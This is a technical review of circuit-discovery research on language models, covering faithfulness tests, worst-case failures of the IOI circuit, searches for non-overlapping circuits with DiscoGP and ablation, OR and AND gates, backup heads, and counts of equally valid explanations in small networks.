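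A minimality test has to define how small δ must be before an edge counts as unnecessary. Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, which they assume contributes nothing, and measure δ for one of the new edges. They repeat this many times to get a distribution of δ for useless edges. The circuit fails the test if any of its own edges has a δ that isn't clearly larger than those values.

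| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built from known programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

The two circuits from GPT-2 small, IOI and Greater-Than, failed every test. Removing about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit or 50% of those in the Greater-Than circuit had little effect on faithfulness.

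If a second circuit replaced the model, the equivalence test would directly test whether two circuits perform equally well. However, it counts only how often one scores higher than the other. A circuit that scores far above the model on half the prompts and far below it on the rest would pass, while one that always scores slightly lower would fail. A circuit is also more likely to pass when the test uses few prompts, and Shi and colleagues didn't study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference.

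Their more lenient tests compare the circuit with random ones as a baseline. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. This shows that the published circuits are far better than chance, but it is less surprising than it sounds, because a random circuit of that size will usually lack some edge that the task needs.

The results from ablating the circuits were less clear. Ablating only the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than ablating the whole model when the ablation used corrupted prompts, but not when it used zeros. A high kill score is therefore weak evidence on its own.

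### Failures that averages hide

A circuit can match the model well on average and fail badly on particular prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the worst cases by testing three published circuits on a million pairs of normal and corrupted prompts. In the results below, the two prompts in a pair differ only in the details that matter for the task.

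| Circuit | Mean KL divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-Than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The Greater-Than circuit did well even on its worst inputs, but the IOI circuit failed on some ordinary sentences. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and the sentence ends with Jacob giving a necklace to someone whose name is left blank. The full model fills in "Stephen", while the circuit fills in "Jacob".

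When any corrupted prompt could be paired with any normal one, so that the place and object could also differ, the mean for IOI rose to 5.15. In this version, the circuit did especially badly on sentences about a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit. Some of the other failures seem to come from the replacement signals. In the Python documentation task, seven of the ten worst pairs shared a single corrupted prompt, which pushed the circuit towards a variable name from that prompt.

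A modest random sample of prompts can give a likely upper bound on a percentile, but no sample can establish the true maximum. With 1,049 random prompts, there is a 95% chance that the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile.

Circuits also tend to fail to reproduce the model's mistakes. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of the 100,000 IOI prompts that Zhang and colleagues generated. With mean ablation, their four kinds of circuit agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Average agreement over all the prompts barely reflects this because the model's errors are so rare. A circuit that always gave the right name would reproduce none of them and still agree with the model on 99.1% of the prompts.

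The errors that the manual circuit fails to reproduce depend partly on heads it leaves out. Zhang and colleagues added heads at selected token positions, and the share of errors that the circuit reproduced on new prompts rose from 14% to 75%. Its agreement on the other prompts fell by only 0.41 points. They then replaced what the added heads read from the object word with what they would have read from "snack". This switched the circuit back to the right name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The object can therefore influence the model's choice of name through heads outside the manual circuit. This fits the trouble with kisses and necklaces, although the model gave the right name in the worst of those cases.

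Chen and colleagues state that a circuit that is faithful on a set of prompts is also faithful, within the same tolerance, on any subset. This isn't true when faithfulness is an average over prompts. A circuit that fails on only 3% of prompts is within a 5-point tolerance on the full set, but not on the subset made up of those failures. The statement holds for the accuracy of their two IOI circuits on the prompts they tested, since both got every prompt right, but perfect accuracy still allows large differences in KL divergence.

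### Scoring a method over many sizes

For each extraction method, Mueller and colleagues measure the faithfulness of circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and draw a curve through the results. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve. It is higher for circuits that do the task well, even if they favor the right answer more strongly than the model does. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1. It increases when faithfulness is either above or below 1, so a lower CMD is better.

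For IOI in GPT-2 small, random circuits have a CMD of 0.75, while EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and a method that learns masks all score 0.03. MIB therefore rates these four methods as equally good, but CMD doesn't measure whether they chose the same edges. CMD also uses average logit differences, so errors in opposite directions on different prompts can cancel out.

Both scores give little weight to small circuits. Circuits with 20% to 100% of the model's edges account for 80% of the area, while those with less than 2% account for only 2%. Most of each score therefore measures circuits far larger than the ones researchers try to interpret, such as the 402-edge ACDC circuit for IOI, which has about 1.2% of GPT-2 small's edges.

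Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an example from subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. One method recovered the behavior even with its smallest circuits. Another recovered nothing until its circuits reached about 1% of the model, and then it overshot, with faithfulness above 1. The second method still had the better CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and a very slightly better CMD. Their alternative score averages over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits much more weight, and the first method scored higher on it (0.76 against 0.59). But this score caps faithfulness at 1, so unlike CMD it doesn't penalize overshooting.

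## Searching for a second circuit

An ordinary extraction method may pick the same one of two interchangeable edges in every run, so researchers have to change the search to find the alternative. They can penalize the method for reusing edges, or delete the first circuit and search what is left. If there are few enough components, they can also test every combination.

### Penalizing overlap

Chen and colleagues built their search on DiscoGP, the method that learns masks and looks for sheaves. They used it to select edges only and left the model's weights alone. Each edge e has a trainable number l_e. The function σ converts this number to a value between 0 and 1, which works roughly like the probability that the sheaf includes the edge. Suppose an earlier run has already found a sheaf R. To find a different one, the new run minimizes

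L = L_fidelity + λ_s · L_sparsity + λ_c · L_complete + λ_o · L_overlap(R)

The λs are weights that set how much each term counts. The terms themselves work as follows:

- L_fidelity is high if the sheaf does the task badly when everything outside it is set to zero.
- L_sparsity is the average of σ(l_e) over all the edges in the model, so every edge adds to the loss.
- L_complete is high if the complement can still do the task.
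- L_overlap(R) is the sum of σ(l_e) over the edges in R, divided by the number of edges in the model.

Only the last term is new. Including an edge adds about λ_s to the loss (divided by the number of edges), or about λ_s + λ_o if R also contains that edge. The penalty therefore discourages reusing edges without forbidding it, and an edge from R will still appear in the second sheaf if it improves fidelity enough.

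The main result is a pair of IOI sheaves in GPT-2 small. Sheaf A has 1,158 edges and sheaf B has 1,289. They share 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in at least one of them, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random selections of these sizes would share about 46. Both sheaves give the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every prompt, though Chen and colleagues used only prompts that the full model gets right. Most of the shared edges are in the early layers, and the edges into MLPs are distributed quite differently across the middle layers of the two sheaves.

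Chen and colleagues also measured the overlap in components rather than edges, and found 64.2%. This figure is less informative because each sheaf involves around 70% of the model's components. The two sheaves mostly connect the same components in different ways.

They ran the same search on other tasks, most of them grammar tests. The last column of this table gives the overlap between two runs that omit the penalty and differ only in their random seeds.

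| Task | Accuracy of the two sheaves | Overlap with penalty | Overlap without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 18.5% |
| "herself" or "himself" | 96.0%, 95.3% | 6.2% | 21.0% |
| "herself" or "themselves" | 98.0%, 91.3% | 5.3% | 21.1% |
| "these eyes" or "these eye" (four versions) | 96.2% to 100% | 5.8% to 7.5% | 19.7% to 25.9% |
| Python documentation | 98.9%, 100% | 11.0% | 21.3% |

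The last column is the baseline for judging a claim about a second circuit. DiscoGP's sheaves already differ a great deal when only the seed changes, so most of the difference between A and B would have been there without the penalty. The penalty still cuts the overlap by about half for Python documentation and by more than two thirds for the other tasks. It also lowers accuracy somewhat; the sheaves found without it all scored at least 97.3%.

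A and B also have the lowest overlap of any pair Chen and colleagues found, and neither comes from the series of 20 penalized IOI runs they list individually. The first two sheaves in that series share 213 edges, an overlap of 12.9%, which is probably closer to what a researcher would get from trying this method once.

### Twenty runs per task

For each task, Chen and colleagues counted how many edges appeared in all 20 sheaves and how many appeared in at least one.

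| Task | Penalty | Edges in all 20 | Edges in at least one | Mean edges per sheaf | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | no | 20 | 6,560 | 987 | 99.95% |
| IOI | yes | 11 | 7,382 | 929 | 99.59% |
| "herself" or "themselves" | no | 26 | 4,531 | 719 | 96.40% |
| "herself" or "themselves" | yes | 10 | 4,890 | 621 | 95.00% |
| Python documentation | no | 39 | 6,719 | 1,101 | 99.61% |
| Python documentation | yes | 18 | 7,314 | 1,000 | 99.04% |

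The 20 penalized IOI sheaves together use 23% of the edges in GPT-2 small, though each uses only about 3%. Even the worst gets 98.8% of the prompts right. The pattern was similar in Pythia-160M, where the penalty reduced the number of edges common to all IOI runs from 50 to 39. Those sheaves were only about 80% accurate, so they are weaker evidence.

Chen and colleagues conclude that more runs don't lead to a common core, and that noise can't explain why so few edges appear every time. The second claim seems too strong. If a method includes an edge in 80% of its runs, the chance that the edge appears in all of 20 independent runs is about 1%. A noisy method would therefore produce a tiny intersection even if most sheaves shared a large set of useful edges.

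The first claim is also doubtful for IOI. In the penalized series, the number of edges common to all the sheaves fell from 213 after two runs to 33 after six and 11 after sixteen, with no further drop in the last four runs. An appendix to the paper describes the remaining edges as "highly robust or essentially indispensable components", which sounds very much like a common core.

### Rerunning the other methods

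DiscoGP might be unusual, so Chen and colleagues also looked for variation in ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning, this time without penalizing overlap. For ACDC, they kept the threshold the same and changed the order in which it visited the heads within a layer. For Edge Pruning, they changed the random seed. These are the results for IOI.

| Method | Edges in all runs | Edges in at least one | Mean edges per circuit | Mean accuracy |
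|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, corrupted prompts | 174 | 608 | 353 | 90.75% |
| ACDC, zero ablation | 302 | 6,951 | 2,195 | 87.50% |
| Edge Pruning, task loss | 35 | 644 | 320 | 98.65% |
| Edge Pruning, KL divergence | 226 | 787 | 499 | 96.95% |

ACDC's circuits overlap more across runs than the paper's argument might suggest. With corrupted prompts, the edges common to all runs make up about half of an average circuit. With zero ablation, they make up only 14%, but the circuits are also six times as large and somewhat less accurate.

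Chen and colleagues ran EAP on prompts that differed only in their names. The resulting circuits overlapped less as they included more edges. However, these circuits did the task relatively poorly, so the result mostly shows that EAP is sensitive to the prompts.

The standard version of Edge Pruning minimizes the KL divergence from the full model's output. With this loss, the least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 34%. When Chen and colleagues replaced it with a loss based only on the right answer, the lowest overlap fell to 6.4%. For Python documentation, the lowest overlap fell similarly, from 34.4% to 10.9%.

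They conclude from this that matching the model's whole output makes the method look more stable than it is, because the circuit must then include edges unrelated to the task. That may be true of some edges, but the same numbers also support a more modest reading, that a looser standard lets more circuits pass. Chen and colleagues judge their sheaves, including A and B, by the same loose standard, since they report accuracy but not KL divergence.

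### Three edges that do most of the task

The 11 edges that all the penalized IOI sheaves share can do most of the task alone. With everything else set to zero, they get more than 90% of the prompts right. Chen and colleagues then searched these 11 edges exhaustively for the smallest selection that still worked well, and found a sheaf with three edges that gets 86.7% right. It is a single chain:

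input → MLP 0 → value of head 10.7 → output

This circuit is strange for IOI. According to Wang and colleagues, head 10.7 is one of the two heads that push against the right answer. Its query and key also receive no input in this circuit, because those edges are set to zero.

The wiring suggests an explanation, though Chen and colleagues don't give one. Without a query or key signal, the head's attention scores are the same at every position, so it attends equally to every token so far. In the full model, this head lowers the logits of the names it attends to. With equal attention, it should lower the repeated name's logit about twice as much as the other name's, because the repeated name occurs twice. The right name would then have the higher logit. This would solve IOI by counting names, without any of the duplicate-token, induction or S-inhibition heads.

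If this is what happens, the three-edge sheaf is sufficient because of a computation the full model doesn't perform. In the full model, head 10.7 gets its normal query and key signals, so it attends to some positions much more than others. Chen and colleagues argue that their sheaves, unlike backup heads, are already active when the model runs normally. But they tested each sheaf with the rest of the model set to zero, which never happens in normal use. The tests show that the edges can do the task under that condition, not that the model relies on them.

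### What happens without those edges

Chen and colleagues tested whether the three edges are necessary by removing only those edges from the full model.

| Edges removed from the full model | IOI accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The model can do without any one of the three edges, but removing any two ruins its performance. The first result holds for the full model, which has other routes from input to output. The paper describes the single removals as taking place within the three-edge sheaf, but that can't be right, because the sheaf is a chain and would fail if any edge were missing.

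The drop after the second removal is hard to explain. Removing one edge breaks the chain, and the model still works, so the chain is evidently unnecessary. Removing a second edge should then make little difference. The damage must come from elsewhere, perhaps from other components that read from MLP 0 or head 10.7. An accuracy of 31% is also well below the 50% expected from guessing. The damaged model ranks the wrong name higher on more than two thirds of the prompts, so something is pushing it toward that name, but Chen and colleagues don't say what.

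They also tested whether sheaves could do without all three edges:

- They deleted the three edges from the penalized IOI sheaves they had already found. Average accuracy fell to 52.3%, which is close to guessing.
- They forbade the three edges during the search. DiscoGP then never found an IOI sheaf with an accuracy above 80%.
- They forbade the edges but searched separately for each of the two kinds of IOI sentence. This time DiscoGP did find sheaves that they describe as highly functional, using less than 3.5% of the model's edges. The complements scored 48.0% and 49.2%.

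Chen and colleagues conclude from the last test that the three edges only seem indispensable because researchers treat IOI as one task. The two kinds of sentence differ in the order of the names. The right answer is the first name in "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", but the second name if the sentence begins with "John and Mary" instead.

This weakens the conclusion a lot. A circuit that only has to handle sentences from the first template can succeed by always choosing the first name, without detecting that a name is repeated. That rule gets every sentence from the other template wrong. The sheaves for the separate templates may therefore solve an easier problem than IOI, and testing each one on the other template would help show whether they do. For IOI as a whole, the evidence is that DiscoGP can't find an accurate sheaf without at least one of the three edges.

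### Why the complement of sheaf A fails

The results for sheaves A and B seem contradictory. Sheaf B gets every prompt right. The complement of sheaf A contains 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges (93%), along with about 30,000 others, but gets only 46.2% of prompts right. If B is a second circuit for the task, it isn't obvious why the model fails without A when nearly all of B remains.

Chen and colleagues don't address this directly, but their other results suggest that the 96 shared edges are the cause. Removing A also removes those edges from B. Since no search without the three-edge chain got above 80%, both A and B must contain at least part of it. They probably contain all of it, as all 20 sheaves in the penalized series do. In that case, removing A also removes the chain from B, and sheaves without the chain score about 52%.

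The completeness term also contributes, because it rewards the search for choosing edges whose removal disables the rest of the model. A low score for the complement is therefore partly a result of the training and doesn't show that the rest of the model has nothing useful for the task.

If A and B do share the three-edge chain, the 4.1% overlap overstates how different they are. The chain alone gets 86.7% right, which is nearly three quarters of the way from guessing to a perfect score. The more than a thousand other edges in each sheaf would account only for the rest, and Chen and colleagues write that these extra edges "may or may not contribute" to how a sheaf works. Removing any useless edges from both sheaves before comparing them would give a more meaningful overlap.

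The search found sets of edges that are nearly separate and equally accurate, and Chen and colleagues state a theorem giving conditions under which such pairs exist. But the search didn't find two circuits for IOI that are separate in the stronger sense, where either one could be removed and the other would still perform the task.

### Removing the circuit and searching again

A researcher can test for that stronger kind of independence by deleting the first circuit from the model and running the extraction again on what remains. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) does this for a task about living and non-living things. A model should predict a person, such as "engineer", after "The bridge was inspected by the", and something inanimate, such as "storm", after "The bridge was flooded by the". The score is the average logit of about 400 to 450 nouns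 for people, minus the average logit of a similar number of inanimate nouns.

They used EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and three larger models, with 500 pairs of sentences for extraction and about 4,000 others for evaluation. To measure faithfulness, they ran the model on the "flooded" sentence and restored the signals from the "inspected" sentence along the circuit's edges. A faithfulness of 1 means restoring them shifts the score all the way to its value for "inspected", and 0 means it has no effect. For each model, they chose the smallest tested circuit whose faithfulness was at least 0.85.

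Then they removed that circuit and searched again. They also tried a milder version in which they removed only the 20 highest-scoring connections. (A connection here can include more than one edge, because Punzo and colleagues combined the edges into a head's query, key and value.)

| Model | Edges in the removed circuit | Best faithfulness after removing the circuit | Best faithfulness after removing the top 20 | Faithfulness of the whole model without the top 20 |
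|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3,188 | 0.0004 | 0.024 | 0.014 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42,230 | 0.0002 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12,570 | 0.0001 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 28,099 | 0.00003 | 0.016 | 0.015 |

Removing just 20 connections was enough to keep the second search from finding a useful circuit in any of the models. Those particular connections mattered, because removing other sets of 20 did far less damage. Punzo and colleagues tried consecutive groups of 20 from further down the ranking, as well as 100 random samples. Even the most damaging of these left the models with a faithfulness of 0.58 to 0.74.

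The last two columns of the table are nearly identical. After Punzo and colleagues removed the top 20 connections, the whole remaining model could hardly do the task, and the new search found no part of it that did much better. The search therefore adds little to what the ablation had already shown, though they take its failure as evidence that the circuit isn't just one of many equivalent alternatives.

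More importantly, this test can only find a second circuit that works without any of the edges in the first. Suppose a model has two circuits for a task:

- input → MLP 0 → head X → output
- input → MLP 0 → head Y → output

Each circuit has three edges, and the two share one of their five distinct edges, an overlap of 20%. Either circuit can do the task alone. But if a researcher deletes the first, the shared edge goes too, which disconnects the second from the input, and a new search finds nothing. The researcher might conclude that the model has only one circuit, even though heads X and Y are interchangeable.

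Something like this is quite likely in the animacy task. In all four models, the connection from the input to MLP 0 received one of the highest scores. MLP 0 contributes little to the output directly, so Punzo and colleagues suggest that it prepares information about the verb for later components. If most routes through the model start there, removing that one connection would disable many different circuits.

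The IOI sheaves are an example of this problem. Applied to sheaf A, the removal test would very likely miss sheaf B, because the complement of A performs at chance level. Yet B gets every prompt right, and the two sheaves share only 4.1% of their combined edges. The results for IOI and animacy are therefore compatible. A network can have both many alternative circuits and an essential core if the alternatives all pass through the core.

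Punzo and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits, noting that a backup mechanism might show up only with a different objective, different data or a much larger set of edges. When they repeated the extraction with different samples of sentences, the circuits overlapped by 80% to 100%, but this shows only that the method is stable.

The test would be more informative if, after deleting the circuit, a researcher restored the few connections that seem to be bottlenecks, such as the one from the input to MLP 0, and searched again. If this search finds a faithful circuit, the model has alternatives that depend on some of the same connections. If it finds none, the case for a single circuit is much stronger.

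### Testing every subset

If a group of components is small enough, a computer can test every subset. Twelve components, for example, have 2^12 = 4,096 subsets. Yavuz (2026) tested groups of individual neurons inside MLPs this way in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*

The study was a response to a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company. The model Qwen3-32B answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba" instead, and removing 18 random neurons had no such effect. This shows that the group matters, but not whether the model needed all 18 to be intact or whether a different group would have done just as well.

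Yavuz used smaller models and questions that take two steps to answer, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model first has to work out the main character, Simba, which Yavuz calls the bridge, and then the killer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their values at the last token with their values from a simpler question, in this case "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" If the model then gave the bridge a higher logit than the right answer, the answer had "flipped".

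Replacing all 12 neurons flipped the answer on most of the questions, and replacing 12 random ones never did. Yavuz then tested every subset of the 12 and looked for pairs of subsets that shared no neurons but could each flip the answer when replaced.

| Model | Questions tested | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Flipped by separate subsets | Size of smallest subset that flips the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
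| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 | 1 to 6 neurons |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 | 1 to 8 neurons |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 | 1 to 7 neurons |

In Gemma-3-1B, every question but one had two non-overlapping subsets of neurons that each flipped the answer. The exception couldn't have had two, because its smallest such subset contained seven of the 12 neurons. In Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest subset never had more than six neurons, so two could have fit for every question, but only three of the ten questions had a non-overlapping pair.

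Separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident in its answer. Yavuz measured confidence as the right answer's original lead over the bridge, in logits. Of the 15 questions with a lead below 4, 13 had separate subsets that flipped the answer, compared with 4 of the 13 questions with a lead of 4 or more. This analysis was exploratory, and Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the results for Qwen3-1.7B. Questions with large leads may also differ from the rest in other ways.

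This pattern is to be expected, though, because the neurons' effects mostly added up, with few strong interactions between pairs. If each of the 12 neurons reduced the lead by half a logit, any four could flip an answer with a lead of 1.8 logits, so the group would contain three separate subsets that work. With a lead of 3.8 logits, flipping the answer would take eight neurons, and any two groups of eight would overlap. The neurons do the same thing in both cases, so whether the group contains separate working subsets depends only on the size of the lead.

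For this reason, the result is weaker evidence about multiple circuits than it first seems. Two separate subsets may just be different groups of neurons that all push in the same direction. They are also sufficient in a different sense from the IOI sheaves. A sheaf has to perform the task with the rest of the model set to zero, but these neurons only have to change one answer while the rest of the model runs normally.

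The effect also isn't entirely specific to the bridge. Yavuz replaced the same neurons with their values from an unrelated two-step question, which typically removed 85% to 92% of the right answer's lead. Some subsets may therefore flip the answer more by disrupting "Scar" than by promoting "Simba". Yavuz identified the separate pairs from the logits and didn't check what text the model would produce. He did check four subsets of four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B on the Lion King question. All of them made the model answer "Simba", but they all contained the same two neurons.

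An earlier experiment in the same paper shows how a search for alternative circuits can go wrong. Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B to choose the capital of a country from two options, and selected 12 neurons that mattered when set to zero. Zeroing them reduced the model's lead for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. For 8 of the 10 questions, the group contained separate subsets that each produced at least half of the full effect, which would usually count as evidence of redundancy. However, the neurons' values were nearly the same on every question, so replacing them with values from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The model depended on this constant signal, which apparently carried no information about any particular capital.

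Zero ablation can thus produce many interchangeable groups that are unrelated to the task's content. Some edges in DiscoGP's sheaves may also be there only to supply a constant signal. Repeating a search with values from other prompts instead of zeros would help identify them.

Testing every subset gives a definite answer, but only about the components in the group. Yavuz picked neurons mainly for their individual effects, so the groups may leave out neurons that matter only in combination. The number of subsets also doubles with every component added. The 11 edges common to the IOI sheaves have 2,048 subsets, so Chen and colleagues could test them all. The 26 heads in the standard IOI circuit have about 67 million, and each would need testing on many prompts.

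## Why one model can contain several sufficient circuits

The smallest model with two sufficient circuits has two parallel paths, A and B, that lead into one component. The component responds fully if either path delivers a signal. Ablating only B leaves the output unchanged, so A passes a sufficiency test. B passes for the same reason. Keeping only A is the same experiment as ablating only B, so the result that makes A look sufficient also makes B look unnecessary.

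### OR, AND and additive gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this arrangement an OR gate. In an AND gate, the component responds only if both signals arrive, and in an additive gate, each signal adds its own share to the response. The researchers built all three gates in a tiny transformer with two heads, A and B, by changing the function after the heads. In this table, x is the sum of the heads' outputs. Each head outputs 1, except that B outputs 1.5 in the additive version.

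| Gate | Function | Both heads | Only A | Only B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | max(0, x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − max(0, 1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Additive | max(0, x) | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

Only the OR gate gives two circuits that each reproduce the full output. The AND gate needs both heads. In the additive gate, head B alone produces 60% of the output, so whether it counts as sufficient depends on the tolerance.

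The boundaries between these gates are not sharp. The OR function saturates when x reaches 1, so more input doesn't change its output. If each head output 0.5 instead of 1, the same function would return 0.5 for one head and 1 for both, so the heads' effects would add. A component in a real model could therefore act as an OR gate on prompts that produce strong signals and as an additive gate on others.

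The metric can also make an additive gate look like an OR gate. Suppose the right name starts 1 logit behind the wrong one, and two heads each add 2 logits in its favor. With both heads it leads by 3, and with either one alone it leads by 1. Each head is sufficient if the researcher measures accuracy, but recovers only a third of the lead if the metric is logit difference. This may partly explain why Edge Pruning's circuits varied more when it optimized for the right answer than when it optimized to match the model's whole output.

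According to Chen, Yang and colleagues, the smallest faithful circuit must contain every edge of the AND and additive gates, but only one edge from each OR gate. A model with ten two-edge OR gates would then have 2^10 = 1,024 equally small circuits for the same task. These circuits would all share their AND and additive edges, so OR gates most naturally produce circuits with a common core. But two nearly separate circuits are possible if an OR gate near the output joins two long paths.

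### OR gates in GPT-2 small

Noising signals one at a time misses OR gates, while denoising them one at a time misses AND gates. Chen, Yang and colleagues used this difference to sort the edges of IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. They extracted one circuit by noising and another by denoising, then labelled edges found only in the noising circuit as AND, edges found only in the denoising circuit as OR, and edges found in both as additive.

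Chen, Yang and colleagues checked the labels by removing one or two edges into the same component. Removing one OR edge had little effect. For AND edges, removing one did about as much damage as removing two, while for additive edges the second removal added much more damage. The check is partly circular, because a noising search leaves out edges whose individual removal has little effect. The labels also depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If one circuit is much larger, it will contain many additive edges that the other lacks, and the method will mislabel them. They therefore used circuits of about equal size.

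They then compared the gates found with ACDC against the roles that Wang and colleagues had assigned to the heads. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, while AND gates usually joined heads with different roles. The output summed the contributions of the three name-mover heads. This comparison is based on reading the circuit diagrams, not on a count, but it suggests that alternative circuits can exist because the model has several heads that do the same job and a faithful circuit needs only some of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues similarly suggest that when a model has redundant routes, small differences in the prompts can determine which ones a pruning method keeps.

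It is less clear how much of the variation between runs comes from OR gates. Chen, Yang and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds, first by noising alone and then by combining noising and denoising. For IOI circuits with 1,000 edges, the combined method lowered the average number of edges on which two circuits differed. The reduction was 90 edges for Edge Pruning, 22 for ACDC and 5 for EAP. Two circuits of that size can differ on up to 2,000 edges. The combined version of Edge Pruning also averages two separately trained masks, which would reduce random variation even in a model without OR gates.

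### Counting every explanation of a small network

In a very small network, researchers can test every possible circuit instead of relying on a search. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* to find out whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. Similarly, a circuit explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the usual criteria.

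Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. They looked for explanations in two ways:

- **Circuit first.** They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and kept those that made no errors. Then they looked for ways to label each neuron with a logic gate that fits its activations.
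- **Algorithm first.** They wrote down a formula for XOR, such as "at least one input is 1, but not both", and looked for neurons that carry its intermediate values. To test a match, they copied a neuron's value from a run on one input into a run on another, and checked that the output changed as the formula predicts.

The first approach found 85 error-free circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The second approach tested only two formulas, both of which matched the network perfectly, and found 159 ways to assign their intermediate values to neurons.

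When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the researchers found no explanation. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one assignment.

These counts exaggerate how many different explanations there are. An error-free circuit often stays error-free when it gains a useless connection, and the count includes both versions. Many of the interpretations are also the same in practice. In one example, a neuron reads from two others. The first is on unless both inputs are 1, and the second is on only if neither input is 1, so the second is never on while the first is off. The labels "on if either neuron is on" and "copies the first neuron" differ only in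 that impossible case, but they count as two interpretations.

The same applies to the algorithms. For the network in that example, Méloux and colleagues tested all 56 XOR formulas up to a certain depth, and four matched perfectly. All four check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are. Two of them use the same neurons and differ only in which values count as 0 and 1. The location really is ambiguous, though, because two neurons in the first hidden layer carry the information that at least one input is 1, and either one fits the formula.

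The implications of these results for language models are unclear, because language models are far larger and trained on far more tasks. Larger networks had more explanations, but networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer, at least up to four gates. The problem isn't limited to two-input logic. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 error-free circuits in its last few layers alone. They found several explanations even in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate, so this kind of ambiguity can arise without training.

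### Backup heads and the hydra effect

Trained transformers have another kind of redundancy, in which ablating one component changes the behavior of another. Wang and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's name-mover heads normally copy the right name to the output, while eight backup heads do so only after an ablation disables the name-movers. McGrath and colleagues (2023) similarly found that when they ablated an important head or layer, another component compensated, which they called the hydra effect.

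This can happen because later components receive different inputs when a head's output disappears from the residual stream.

Ablating one component doesn't distinguish a backup from an OR gate, since the model can still produce the answer in both cases. Denoising, which inserts a component's output from a normal run into a corrupted run, should distinguish them. In an OR gate, inserting the other component's output restores the answer. If that component is only a backup, its normal output doesn't contain the answer, so inserting it does little.

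Chen and colleagues say the two IOI sheaves are active in normal runs and aren't backups. But they tested each sheaf by setting the rest of the model to zero, and that kind of ablation activates backup heads. A sheaf without the name-movers could therefore succeed by using backups that do nothing in a normal run.

Removing all of sheaf A doesn't settle the question either, because that also removes the edges it shares with B. A better test would remove only the 1,062 edges unique to A and, separately, only the 1,193 edges unique to B. If B is purely a backup, removing its unique edges from an otherwise intact model should change almost nothing, even in the logit difference. Researchers could also compare the signals on B's edges in a normal run with those in the isolated sheaf. If they differ a lot, the isolated sheaf isn't doing what the model normally does.

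### The subset-sum theorem

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect several circuits. They assume that each edge has a fixed effect on the logits, so that the logits of a circuit C are roughly

logits(C) = baseline + sum of the effects of the edges in C

A model has so many possible circuits that some should have nearly the same total effect when the effects of their edges are summed. Suppose there are 20 edges, each of which changes the right answer's lead on one prompt by between −1 and 1 logits. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 of them. Each choice gives a sum between −10 and 10, which can take 2,001 values when rounded to the nearest 0.01, so an average of about 92 circuits share each value.

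Chen and colleagues extend this to several prompts and logits. With D numbers to match, circuits of s edges and a largest effect of M on any one number, rounding to multiples of δ leaves at most

K = (⌈2sM/δ⌉ + 1)^D

combinations of values, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If there are more than K circuits with s edges, at least two must nearly agree on everything. To get two circuits with little overlap, they count how many circuits overlap a given one by more than some limit. If enough circuits share the same rounded values, they can't all be that similar to one another.

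If the model's top answer leads every other token by at least γ logits, and every logit changes by less than γ/2, the top answer stays the same. Small differences between the sums therefore don't affect accuracy.

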